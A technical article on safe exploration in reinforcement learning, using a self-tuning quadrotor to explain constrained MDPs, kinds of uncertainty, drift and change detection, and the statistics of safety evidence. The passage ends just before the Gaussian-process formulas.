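# Safe exploration when the environment is noisy, uncertain and changing

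## What safe exploration is, and what noise, ignorance and change each add

Safe exploration means learning by trying new actions while keeping harm within a stated limit during the learning itself. It is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves by acting, observing the results and adjusting. An agent must try new actions to keep improving, but some of them will do damage, and it often cannot tell in advance which. Most of the difficulty comes from having to limit harm while the agent is still learning. If a drone controller crashes six drones in training, those crashes count as harm even if it later flies well.

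Real environments make safe exploration harder because measurements and outcomes are partly random, the agent's knowledge has gaps, and conditions change while it learns. A small drone, for example, faces all three problems in a single afternoon.

### A drone that tunes itself in flight

One example is a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, that has to follow a set path. Its controller compares where the drone is with where it should be and corrects the difference. A few numbers, called gains, determine how strongly it corrects. The simplest controller in the quadrotor experiments of *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) had two gains. The drone responds sluggishly when the gains are low, but high gains make it overcorrect and oscillate, and it may crash.

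Engineers usually tune a drone controller's gains by hand. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) uses an algorithm instead. The function $J(a)$ measures how well the drone flies with gains $a$, and higher is better. Each test flight gives a noisy measurement, $\hat J(a) = J(a) + \omega$, where $\omega$ is a random error with mean zero. The algorithm has no model of the drone and starts from gains that work, though perhaps badly. Every set of gains it tries must satisfy $J(a) \ge J_{\min}$ with high probability.

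Their method assumes that $J$ stays the same from flight to flight. The running example keeps their task but lets the wind rise and drop and the battery run down, as they would over a longer day of flying. *Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight* (Sánchez Roncero, Andersson and Ögren, 2026) studies a 38-gram quadrotor whose available thrust falls as the battery discharges and dips further whenever the motors work hard. To hold a circle of radius $r$ at speed $v$, a drone of mass $m$ needs a thrust of $m\sqrt{g^2 + (v^2/r)^2}$, where $g$ is gravitational acceleration. On a one-metre circle, their drone needs 0.57 newtons at 3.36 metres per second and 0.73 at 4.08, before air drag and steering. The default software capped the requested thrust at 0.732 newtons, which leaves almost nothing for corrections at the higher speed, and a draining battery delivers less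 than the controller requests. Controller gains that keep the drone on the circle with a fresh battery may therefore fail to do so later in the same flight.

### The decision model

The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the drone is in some state (position, speed, tilt, charge), takes an action (a thrust and turning command), moves to a new state partly by chance, and receives a reward for staying near its path. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state, so each choice of gains gives the drone a different policy.

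In symbols, an MDP consists of states $S$, actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ and a reward $r(s,a)$. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and its value over a flight of $H$ steps is

$$V_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{h=0}^{H} \gamma^h\, r(s_h, a_h)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ averages over chance and the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less.

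*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes exploration as taking actions that seem less than ideal given what the agent knows, but that teach it something. It mentions two common methods: the agent sometimes picks an action at random, or it assumes that any untested action is excellent until experience shows otherwise. Either method is fine in a video game, but on a drone the optimistic one would seek out controller gains that nobody has flown.

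Harm enters the model as a separate signal, a cost $c(s,a)$, which is zero when nothing bad happens. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds this cost and a budget $d$, and asks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi V_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c(\pi) \le d,$$

where $V_c$ has the same form as $V_r$ with costs in place of rewards. Why not simply subtract crashes from the reward? Because then a fast enough lap could pay for a crash. The constraint rules out that trade.

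### Four meanings of "safe"

The CMDP budget limits cost on average, but cost can be limited in other ways. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count seven common formulations. Four ideas cover most of them. Let $C$ be the total cost of one flight.

A budget on expected cost requires $\mathbb{E}_\pi[C] \le d$. Good flights can offset bad ones.

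A chance constraint limits how often the drone enters an unsafe state at all, however long it stays there:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\left[s_h \in S_{\text{unsafe}} \text{ for some } h \le H\right] \le \delta.$$

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) looks only at the bad end. Rank all flights by cost, take the worst share $\alpha$, and limit their average:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_\eta \left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\max(C - \eta,\, 0)]\right\} \le d_\alpha.$$

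The strictest version requires the cost at every step $h$ to stay within a per-step limit $d_{\text{step}}$ with probability 1, $\mathbb{P}_\pi[c(s_h,a_h) \le d_{\text{step}}] = 1$.

The same set of gains, flown on the same drone in the same wind, can meet some of these criteria and fail others. Suppose 99 flights in 100 are clean and one ends in a crash, when a gust catches the drone in mid-turn. A crash takes 50 minutes to repair, and a clean flight needs no repair. The average repair time is half a minute per flight, which is within a budget of one minute. The chance of a crash is 1%, which is within a limit of 5%. But the worst 5% of flights, one crash and four clean flights in every hundred, average 10 minutes of repair, which exceeds a CVaR limit of 5 minutes. The gains also fail the no-violation rule, because one flight crashes.

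The period over which the limit applies matters as much as the formula. Learning takes many flights, and if each has an independent 1% chance of a crash, the chance of at least one crash in a hundred flights is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, about 63%.

Wachi and colleagues show how these definitions are related. The chance of ever being in an unsafe state is at most the sum of the chances at each step, and that sum equals the expected number of unsafe steps. So a drone that keeps its expected number of unsafe steps below 0.01 also keeps its chance of entering the unsafe region below 1%. The converse does not hold, because a drone that enters the region on 1% of flights but stays there for 200 steps averages two unsafe steps per flight. They also show that a limit on total cost that must hold on every flight is equivalent to a per-step limit equal to the remaining budget, which can change even when the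 environment doesn't. For example, if the drone starts with a budget of 10 units and incurs a cost of 3, the limit for its next step is 7 (ignoring discounting).

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, considered a rule of no violations too restrictive for most environments, since there is nearly always a tiny chance that an unlucky run of events will break the machine. If gusts have no upper limit, for example, a drone can meet the rule only by staying on the ground. The expected-cost budget has a different problem. Wachi and colleagues observe that many algorithms built on it aim to reach the required level of safety only once learning has finished, which may be fine in a simulator but isn't safe exploration.

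### What the agent does not know, and what nobody could

Epistemic uncertainty is what the agent does not know but could learn from more data. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that remains however much it learns. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by comparing a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". A person might give even odds on both, but a dictionary would remove only the uncertainty about the word.

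The distinction between noise and ignorance may not matter for a single prediction, but it can matter a great deal for safety. For example, the drone might lose its position signal and keep trying to regain it, with a 50% chance of success on the first attempt. If interference blocks each attempt independently half the time, the chance that ten attempts all fail is about one in a thousand. If instead the receiver either works or is broken, and the drone does not know which, the chance that all ten fail is one in two. Averaging the two possible receivers into one that works half the time would make the plan look nearly riskless. Moldovan and Abbeel constructed a similar example, in which a policy counts as safe under the average of two possible worlds but unsafe once the calculation includes the agent's uncertainty about which world it is in.

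The line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on what the agent measures. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that an extra measurement turns some of what looked like chance into something a learner can learn. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, makes the same point. For example, a drone controller with no reading of the battery's voltage sees identical commands produce different thrust for no visible reason. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues compared two controllers with the same command range, both trained on the same battery model, and gave only one of them the voltage. When the real drone flew a circle at 3.84 metres per second, average tracking error was 7.23 centimetres with the voltage and 8.53 without it. Twenty racing laps took 95.24 seconds with the voltage and 99.76 without it. The exact gains are uncertain because there were only a handful of flights per condition.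 Still, in simulation on the same circle, a controller given a constant in place of the voltage performed much like the one without the input, so the information seems to matter and not merely the extra input.

An extra measurement can reduce aleatoric uncertainty but increase epistemic uncertainty, because the learner has more to fit and so needs more data.

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) object that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" each for several different quantities, and that a split between the two computed from limited data is only an estimate, sometimes a poor one. They would instead define uncertainty in terms of a decision, as the loss one expects after choosing the best available action. The reducible part is the loss that further data would be expected to remove. This definition suits the drone rather well,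 because finding out exactly how badly a hopeless set of gains would fly is not worth a flight. For most purposes, though, it is enough to ask whether more flights in the same conditions would resolve the uncertainty.

### Three places where randomness gets in

The transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ describe randomness in outcomes. For example, the drone may issue the same command from the same state, but a gust carries it somewhere else. Sensor noise corrupts the reading without moving the drone, though the controller may then try to correct an error that does not exist. Actuator noise makes the force differ from the one commanded. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Accurate Control under Voltage Drop for Rotor Drones* that the electronics driving the motors run open-loop in most drones, so nothing corrects a rotor that spins too slowly. Some of the difference between command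 and force is systematic and learnable, such as the part caused by the battery, and some is not.

These kinds of noise call for different remedies. Repeated flights average out sensor noise in the performance readings. They also give the drone a better estimate of how often gusts push it off course, but they don't reduce the gusts. Actuator noise makes the drone test something slightly different from what it chose. The safe set is the set of actions or settings that the agent currently has grounds to treat as safe, and an action chosen near its edge may fall outside it. The usual precaution is to keep a safety margin, which is a distance between the estimated value of the safety measure and its limit.

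The tuning formulation of Berkenkamp and colleagues combines all this into the single error term $\omega$, which changes what the guarantee covers. The condition $J(a) \ge J_{\min}$ concerns the underlying performance of the gains, so one gusty flight can score below the threshold without violating the condition. "With high probability" refers to the risk that noisy data have misled the algorithm about $J$, not the risk of a bad gust on the next flight. They argue that an unstable controller scores much worse over a long enough flight, so the threshold should exclude most unstable ones. That seems reasonable in a calm room, but less obviously so outdoors.

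### Drift, shifts and returns

Everything described so far could happen in an environment that never changes. Non-stationarity is change over time in the environment's dynamics, rewards, costs or limits. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, add a label $\tau$ for the current conditions to each of these parts of the CMDP, so that $P^{(\tau)}$, $r^{(\tau)}$, $c^{(\tau)}$ and $d^{(\tau)}$ can each differ from one period to the next. Gradual change is called drift, and sudden change is called a shift. Some conditions also go away and come back.

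| Event | Timing | What it alters |
|---|---|---|
| The battery runs down | Drift | Dynamics: the same command gives less thrust |
| Someone switches on a fan | Shift | Dynamics |
| The operator fits a fresh battery every few flights | Recurring | Dynamics, which return to earlier values |
| People walk into the flying area | Shift | Costs: the same crash does more harm |
| A lower speed limit applies every evening | Recurring | The limit itself |

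Drift is easy to miss because nothing goes wrong at any single moment. Liu and colleagues show a drone under a standard controller sinking slowly through a long flight as its voltage falls. Shifts are abrupt, both when a disturbance starts and when it ends. In the flight tests of *Direct Rotor Thrust Sensing and Feedback Control for Disturbance Rejection of Multirotors* (2026), researchers blew air upward at a hovering drone in steps of increasing speed. The conventional controller's position error peaked when the wind started. It peaked again when the wind stopped, because the controller had adjusted to the wind.

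Whether a change counts as drift or as a shift depends partly on the timescale. Liu and colleagues assume that the lift lost to the battery changes at a bounded rate, reasoning that voltage cannot jump. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues, who fly more aggressively, added a term to their battery model for sharp voltage dips at the onset of load, which cut typical voltage prediction error on held-out flights from 50.2 to 32.1 millivolts. They can both be right, because a dip that takes a fraction of a second is smooth when measured often enough but can still be abrupt for a controller in the middle of a tight turn.

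The dips are also awkward because the drone causes them. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments*, separates change that comes from outside, change that the agent causes, and mixtures of the two. Aggressive test flights drain the battery faster, so exploration alters what it is measuring.

How much of a change the agent can observe also matters, and the taxonomy in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) treats this as a separate dimension, alongside what changes and when. A drone with a voltmeter can treat battery charge as part of its context, the current operating conditions on which dynamics and safe limits depend. The environment is then fixed, with charge as one more variable. Without the voltmeter, the dynamics and safe limits seem to shift as the battery drains. *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary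 Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection* (2021) accordingly lists noisy or missing sensors among the sources of non-stationarity.

Change adds to noise and ignorance the problem that evidence goes out of date. A thousand tosses give a good estimate of a coin's bias, but the estimate no longer applies if the coin is swapped. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use this case to argue that when sudden change is possible, even assessing one's uncertainty becomes difficult, if not impossible. In *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters*, Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe (2023) showed on a real quadrotor that a tuning method that assumes fixed conditions can fail when conditions change, both while it is still searching and after it has settled on its gains. Settings that had been in the safe set were no longer safe. A change in the safety limit can also make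 settings unsafe, even if the drone flies exactly as before.

### Where the problem came from, and why the early world stood still

Research on safe exploration in MDPs goes back at least to 2008, when Hans and colleagues published a method that judged safety from the best current estimate of the dynamics. Moldovan and Abbeel objected in 2012 that this ignored how uncertain the estimate was. They also objected to an assumption in most exploration theory, that the agent can eventually reach any state from any other and so can recover from any mistake. This assumption fails for a helicopter, which can't recover from a crash. They instead allowed only policies that keep the probability of returning home above a chosen level, and tested them on simulated Martian terrain. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), Turchetta and colleagues extended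 safe tuning methods from choosing single settings to making sequences of decisions, for a rover on an unknown map. In their model, every action has one fixed result.

Also in 2016, Amodei and colleagues listed safe exploration among their concrete AI safety problems and called it arguably the most studied of them. They noted that hard-coded rules are often enough in practice, such as one that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when few things can go wrong and the designers know them all, but it is unlikely to work for a power grid. The list has a separate entry for robustness when conditions differ from those in training. A drone with a fading battery in a rising wind faces both problems at once, but research on them developed largely separately. As late as 2026, both Coursey and colleagues and Tomashevskiy described work on safe learning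 in changing environments as limited.

Part of the reason is logical. Holzapfel and colleagues call the search for advance safety guarantees under arbitrary change an ill-posed problem. If conditions can change in any way between flights, past readings put no limit on what happens next, even for gains the drone has flown a hundred times, so even repeating yesterday's flight is exploration. Any proof therefore needs an assumption about how future conditions relate to past ones, and the simplest is that nothing changes. Under that assumption every old reading still counts in full, and a short indoor tuning session comes close to satisfying it.

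Weaker assumptions are possible if one can bound the speed of change, require a minimum time between changes, measure the context, or keep a fallback action that is trusted in advance to take over when nothing else is known to be safe. Holzapfel and colleagues combine a minimum time between changes with a backup controller that works in all conditions. They still need to assume that the drone detects every change that matters, and that the controller gains in use when a change happens do not crash the drone before the backup takes over. It is hard to see how anyone could check the second assumption in advance, since it concerns a flight in conditions the drone has never met.

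## What elementary statistics shows about noise and change together

A drone has flown one set of gains many times, and its operator wants to predict the score of the next flight. Call that score $Y$, and let $\theta$ stand for whatever the operator doesn't know but could learn, here the true average performance of the gains. The law of total variance splits the spread of $Y$ in two:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid\theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\theta])}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

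The aleatoric term is the spread that would remain if $\theta$ were known, averaged over its possible values. The epistemic term measures how much the predicted average varies across those values. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) credits Depeweg and colleagues with formalising this reading of the identity in 2018 for models with hidden variables.

Suppose single flights scatter around their average with variance $\sigma^2$. With no other information, the epistemic term after $n$ flights is about $\sigma^2/n$. The total variance is then $2\sigma^2$ after one flight and $1.01\sigma^2$ after a hundred. A thousand more flights would remove less than 1% of the remaining variance.

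Knowing the total variance isn't enough to determine which plan is safe. Suppose the drone has even odds of regaining its lost position signal, either because of random interference or because its receiver may be broken. Counting success as 1 and failure as 0, the variance of the first attempt is 0.25 in both cases. Trying again helps with interference, where all of the variance is aleatoric, but not with the doubtful receiver, where all of it is epistemic.

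In practice, people estimate both terms from a fitted model, and the labels can then mislead. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) studies fast statistical models that stand in for engineering simulations. These simulations always give the same output for the same input, so the leftover variance that people would usually call aleatoric comes from the fitted models' own errors. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) uses "aleatoric" and "epistemic" only as working labels for the two terms, without assuming that each has a separate cause.

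Variance is also a crude measure of danger. The decomposition is exact, but *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) points out that it summarises uncertainty only through second moments. A crash that lowers the score by $10\sigma$ on one flight in 10,000 adds only 1% to the variance, no more than uncertainty about the mean score adds after a hundred flights.

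### Testing for ignorance, margins for noise

Cautious testing shrinks the epistemic term. The drone can try gains close to well-tested ones, check the results and then move a little further out. More flights won't reduce the wind, so protection against the aleatoric term has to come from a safety margin (more distance from the wall, more thrust in reserve) or from a different action, such as a slower lap. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction for learning agents. Places with high epistemic uncertainty are promising to explore, while places with high aleatoric uncertainty tend to be uninformative or dangerous.

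An agent that mistakes noise for its own lack of knowledge keeps testing. If its rule is to fly a set of gains until the variance of the predicted score drops below $0.5\sigma^2$, it will never stop, because noise alone contributes $\sigma^2$. If gusts crash the drone on 1% of those flights, the crashes will continue while the agent learns almost nothing. *A Unified Uncertainty-Aware Exploration* (Malekzadeh, Hou and Plataniotis, 2024) describes agents that repeatedly return to risky states for this reason.

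Ignoring noise doesn't work either. In a highway-driving simulator, Malekzadeh and colleagues found that an agent guided only by epistemic uncertainty did substantially worse than their own method, which penalises both epistemic uncertainty and noise. They measured reward, which included penalties for unsafe driving, so the result is indirect evidence about crashes.

The opposite mistake is to treat ignorance as noise. Suppose a bent rotor pushes a drone one unit to the left on every flight, and the designer models this as random error with a standard deviation of one unit. Under this model, averaging 100 flights should reduce the error to about 0.1 units, but the error stays at 1 because every flight is off by the same amount. A few test flights would have revealed the problem so the designer could fix it. Instead, the drone permanently needs a wide safety margin.

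### What a clean record proves

Ignorance about rare failures is expensive to remove. Suppose a new set of gains has flown $n$ times without failing. If its true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of such a run would be $0.999^n$. That chance drops to 5% at

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}994.2,$$

so it takes 2,995 clean flights to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the same relation for medical trials, solved the other way round: after $n$ patients and no adverse events, the upper limit on the event rate is $1 - \alpha^{1/n}$, with $\alpha = 0.05$ for 95% confidence. For small rates this is close to $3/n$.

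*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95% confidence in a bound means that a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test without a failure. It does not mean that the system is 95% likely to meet the bound, because that probability depends on what one believed about the system before the test.

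If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, the 2,995 flights will include three failures on average, so the test is harmless only if the gains were already safe. A single failure along the way raises the requirement to about 4,740 flights. These figures are for one setting. Testing fifty candidate settings would take about 150,000 flights, unless the agent can assume that similar settings behave similarly, as most proofs about safe sets do.

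The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013, and showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars match that rate takes 275 million miles without a fatality. Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, that test-driving alone could not supply enough evidence on deaths and injuries, because the fleets of the time would have needed decades or longer. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites figures from the driverless-taxi company Waymo of 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of December 2025, and 200 million by February 2026. The required distance is now within reach, but Waymo drove those miles in four metropolitan areas, and the calculation assumes that neither the car nor the conditions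 change.

Knowledge from other sources can reduce or increase the number of test miles needed. Zhao and colleagues calculated the mileage for an assessor with only partial prior beliefs, using the least favourable assumption consistent with those beliefs. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million clean miles to conclude that it is at least as safe as they are, while one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million.

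### Small risks over many steps

Now suppose that the agent has nothing left to learn. It knows that each step carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of failure, and it takes 10,000 steps. The chance of at least one failure is about the same as for a hundred flights at 1% each:

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-4})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.63.$$

A drone controller that issues 100 commands a second gets through 10,000 steps in 100 seconds. More data will not lower the 63% risk, because all of it is aleatoric. The drone can lower it only by making each step safer or taking fewer steps. To hold the risk for the whole run to 5%, it would need a per-step risk of about 5 in a million, and demonstrating that level of safety would take about 584,000 steps without a failure, or 58 runs.

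Both calculations assume that trials are independent, which real flights often aren't. Gusts, for example, come on windy days. If the risk is concentrated in a few bad days, the chance of at least one failure is lower than 63%, but a bad day brings several failures. The clean record is also much weaker evidence of safety. In the worst case, 2,995 clean flights on 30 calm days amount to only 30 independent observations, which are consistent with as many as 9.5% of days being bad.

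These calculations also assume a constant failure rate. Zhao and colleagues treat this as an acceptable approximation for a finished vehicle in steady conditions. But a learning agent changes its policy between trials, so part of its record comes from policies it no longer uses.

### A safety margin that drifts

Drift makes matters worse, and we can calculate the effect exactly. Suppose that once per lap the drone measures its thrust reserve, which is the thrust it has beyond what the manoeuvre needs. Each reading has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the true reserve changes by at most $L$ per lap. The controller estimates the present reserve by averaging the last $n$ readings.

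Two errors enter the average. The noise in it has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so the noise error stays within $z\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ most of the time, where $z = 2$ covers about 95% of cases. The readings are also old, by $(n-1)/2$ laps on average, so the average can lag behind the truth by about $Ln/2$. The error is therefore at most about

$$E(n) = \frac{Ln}{2} + \frac{z\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

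Setting the derivative, $L/2 - z\sigma/(2n^{3/2})$, to zero gives the best window and the smallest error:

$$n^* = \left(\frac{z\sigma}{L}\right)^{2/3}, \qquad E(n^*) = 1.5\,(z\sigma)^{2/3}L^{1/3}.$$

With $\sigma = 1$, $z = 2$ and $L = 0.002$, the best window is 100 readings and the error is 0.3. If the drift is eight times faster, the best window shrinks to 25 readings and the error doubles to 0.6.

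| Readings averaged | Error, no drift | Error, $L = 0.002$ | Error, $L = 0.016$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 3.30 |
| 1,600 | 0.05 | 1.65 | 12.85 |

A drone that faces only noise can keep reducing its error by flying longer, and one that faces only drift can rely on its latest reading. With both, a longer record cannot remove all the error, so the drone needs a permanent safety margin. In the slow-drift case, it cannot confirm that a setting is safe if the estimated reserve is below 0.3, however many laps it has flown. When the battery is draining, the error is also in the dangerous direction, because old readings make the reserve look larger than it is.

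Taking readings eight times as often cuts the drift between consecutive readings to an eighth and halves the error. This works only if the noise in each reading is independent, and readings taken close together are often affected by the same gust. If the correlation is 0.5 between consecutive readings, 0.25 between readings two apart, and so on, 100 readings carry about as much information as 33 independent ones. More readings also mean more risk when each one is a test flight.

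The floor is apparently not specific to plain averaging. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) reviews the same trade-off for learning to classify examples whose distribution moves by at most $\Delta$ per step. With the most recent $r$ examples, the sampling error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{r}$ and the drift error to $r\Delta$, so the smallest total error grows as the cube root of $\Delta$. Earlier theory showed that no method can beat that rate in the worst case.

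A running average that gives weight $\alpha$ to the newest reading does no better. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) gives the average's noise as $\sqrt{\alpha}\,\sigma$ and its lag as $\delta/\alpha$ for a drift of $\delta$ per step. Balancing the two again gives an error proportional to $\sigma^{2/3}\delta^{1/3}$. The cube root also appears in *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2026), which presents an algorithm for learning a moving boundary from partly wrong labels.

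The calculation assumes that the drift limit $L$ is known, which Mazzetto and Upfal say is often unrealistic. Their algorithm doesn't need $L$. It starts with the newest example and doubles the window as long as the estimates from the last $r$ and the last $2r$ examples agree to within sampling error. A larger difference indicates drift, so the algorithm stops. Its error is within a constant factor of the best window's, apart from a very small extra term.

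That is an advance in accuracy, but it solves only part of the safety problem. The guarantee is relative to the best achievable error, which depends on the unknown drift, so the drone can choose a good window but still cannot calculate its safety margin.

Estimates can be more accurate if the drift has a regular shape. Baby, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift*, estimate the latest value of a noisy sequence with wavelets, which break a signal into pieces at different timescales. The method needs no drift limit, and its error can be smaller when a few pieces describe the whole trend. It is therefore more promising for a battery that drains along a smooth curve than for wind that changes irregularly.

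### The delay before an alarm

The averaging calculation doesn't cover a shift, in which the reserve drops all at once. To detect a shift, the drone needs an alarm, and with any alarm, faster detection means more false alarms.

The standard method for detecting a change, called CUSUM, keeps a running score. Each new reading raises the score if it fits changed conditions better than the old ones and lowers it otherwise, but the score never goes below zero. An alarm sounds when the score passes a threshold. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, illustrate this with noise of standard deviation 1 whose mean rises by 0.1 at reading 500, far too little to see by eye. With a threshold of 2, the alarm came 60 readings after the change. A threshold of 1 would have caught the change sooner, but it set off a false alarm at reading 112.

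Stricter limits on false alarms cost more time. If the alarm may sound falsely at an average rate of $\alpha$ per reading, the shortest achievable average delay is roughly

$$\frac{|\ln \alpha|}{D},$$

where $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different the readings look after the change. For a shift of $\delta$ in the mean of bell-shaped noise, $D = \delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$. At one false alarm per 10,000 readings, a shift of one standard deviation takes about 18 readings to detect, and a shift a tenth that size takes about 1,840. The formula is exact only in the limit of very rare false alarms, but the pattern is clear enough. Small shifts take a very long time to notice, and for an agent working close to its limit a small shift may be all it takes.

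The formula also assumes that someone knows what the readings look like before and after the change. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, proved a lower bound of the same form without that assumption. Their $D$ compares the new conditions with the most similar conditions that still count as normal. A drone that has to tolerate a wide range of ordinary winds will therefore be slower to notice an abnormal wind.

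The delay is dangerous because the drone keeps acting on a safe set that no longer holds. The drone is also at its most confident then, because a long clean record has shrunk both its epistemic uncertainty and its margin. If a one-standard-deviation shift raises the crash risk to 1% per lap, and the drone takes one reading per lap, it has a 17% chance of crashing in the 18 laps before the alarm.

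Detecting a change is harder if crashes are the only signal. Suppose the risk of a crash rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 per lap. Each crash adds 4.6 to the CUSUM score, each clean lap subtracts 0.01, and the usual threshold for one false alarm in 10,000 laps is 9.2. Two crashes fall just short of the threshold unless they happen on consecutive laps, so it normally takes a third to trigger the alarm. This is a strong reason to monitor something that changes before the drone crashes, such as tracking error or thrust reserve.

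A lower threshold is not always safer, because each false alarm sends the drone to its fallback action or makes it discard good evidence, and it then has to explore again, at some risk. The agent's attitude to risk can also affect the alarm. *Non-stationary Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Jin and Lavaei, 2022) studies agents whose objective has an adjustable attitude to risk. If the designer knows the variation budget (the total amount by which the environment will change), they can design the handling of change separately from the attitude to risk. Otherwise, the method's test for change has to depend on the risk setting.

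### Safety evidence expires

When conditions change, older evidence becomes less useful. In the slow-drift example, an estimate from 1,600 readings is more than five times worse than one from only the last 100. Change is a bigger problem for estimating failure rates, because that takes so many trials. If conditions stay the same for only 500 flights at a time, 500 flights without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.6%, or 1 in 167. Flying the drone for longer can't show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 unless flights under earlier conditions still provide some evidence about the current rate.

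One response is to forget old data gradually. *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Touati and Vincent, 2020) gives recent experience exponentially more weight because what an agent learned in the past may be obsolete. As old data fade, the agent's uncertainty grows back, so it keeps exploring to discover changes. That makes sense for reward, but for safety it means the risk of exploring never ends. The rules in the proofs about moving safe sets include the same fading.

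Evidence gathered before a change can still be partly useful afterwards. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise the common practice of either reusing such evidence in full or discarding it. Their example is a self-driving car that has run without failure in a city in winter and now faces summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. For each season, the assessor also starts out 80% confident that the chance of failure per driving scenario is at most 1 in 10,000. The aim is to show that the chance in summer is at most 1 in 1,000. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the guaranteed confidence in this is 84.4% with no winter evidence and about 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. Those 1,000 count for only about as much as 120 summer ones, and more winter driving soon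 stops helping, because the remaining doubt is about how the seasons compare.

The discount is very sensitive to that doubt. In an earlier calculation, Zhao and colleagues considered a car that had driven 69 million miles in one city without a fatality, enough under their assumptions to show that it was as safe as human drivers there. If the assessor is certain that a second city is no more dangerous, the car needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million more miles without a fatality. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, more than it needed in the first city. The second city requires so many miles partly because the assessor has no direct prior belief about the car's safety there, only the comparison with the first.

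All these discounts need some reason to think that the new conditions are no worse than the old, as when a car is driven from winter into summer. If a drone's battery is draining and the wind is rising, there is reason to expect worse conditions, so even many clean earlier flights are little evidence that the next lap is safe.

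## Proofs that a tested region stays safe, in a fixed world and in a moving one

If similar settings perform similarly, each test flight of a drone also gives evidence about nearby settings, so the drone needs far fewer flights. Several proofs rely on this assumption to show that an agent can start from a single safe setting and extend its safe set, with a high probability of never testing an unsafe setting. Most of these proofs also require each setting's performance to stay fixed over time. A few allow it to change, but no faster than a known rate, and the agent then has to give up part of the region it could otherwise use.

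### Predicting settings that nobody has tried

The proofs use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the value at every untested setting and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. The model treats the unknown values at any group of settings as a draw from a joint bell-shaped distribution. It depends mainly on the kernel, a function $k(x,x')$ that sets how closely the values at settings $x$ and $x'$ vary together. A common choice is $k(x,x') = \exp(-d^2/2\ell^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between the two settings and the length scale $\ell$ determines how far from a tested setting the result still informs predictions.

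After $n$ noisy readings $\mathbf{y}_n$, the prediction and its variance at any setting $x$ are

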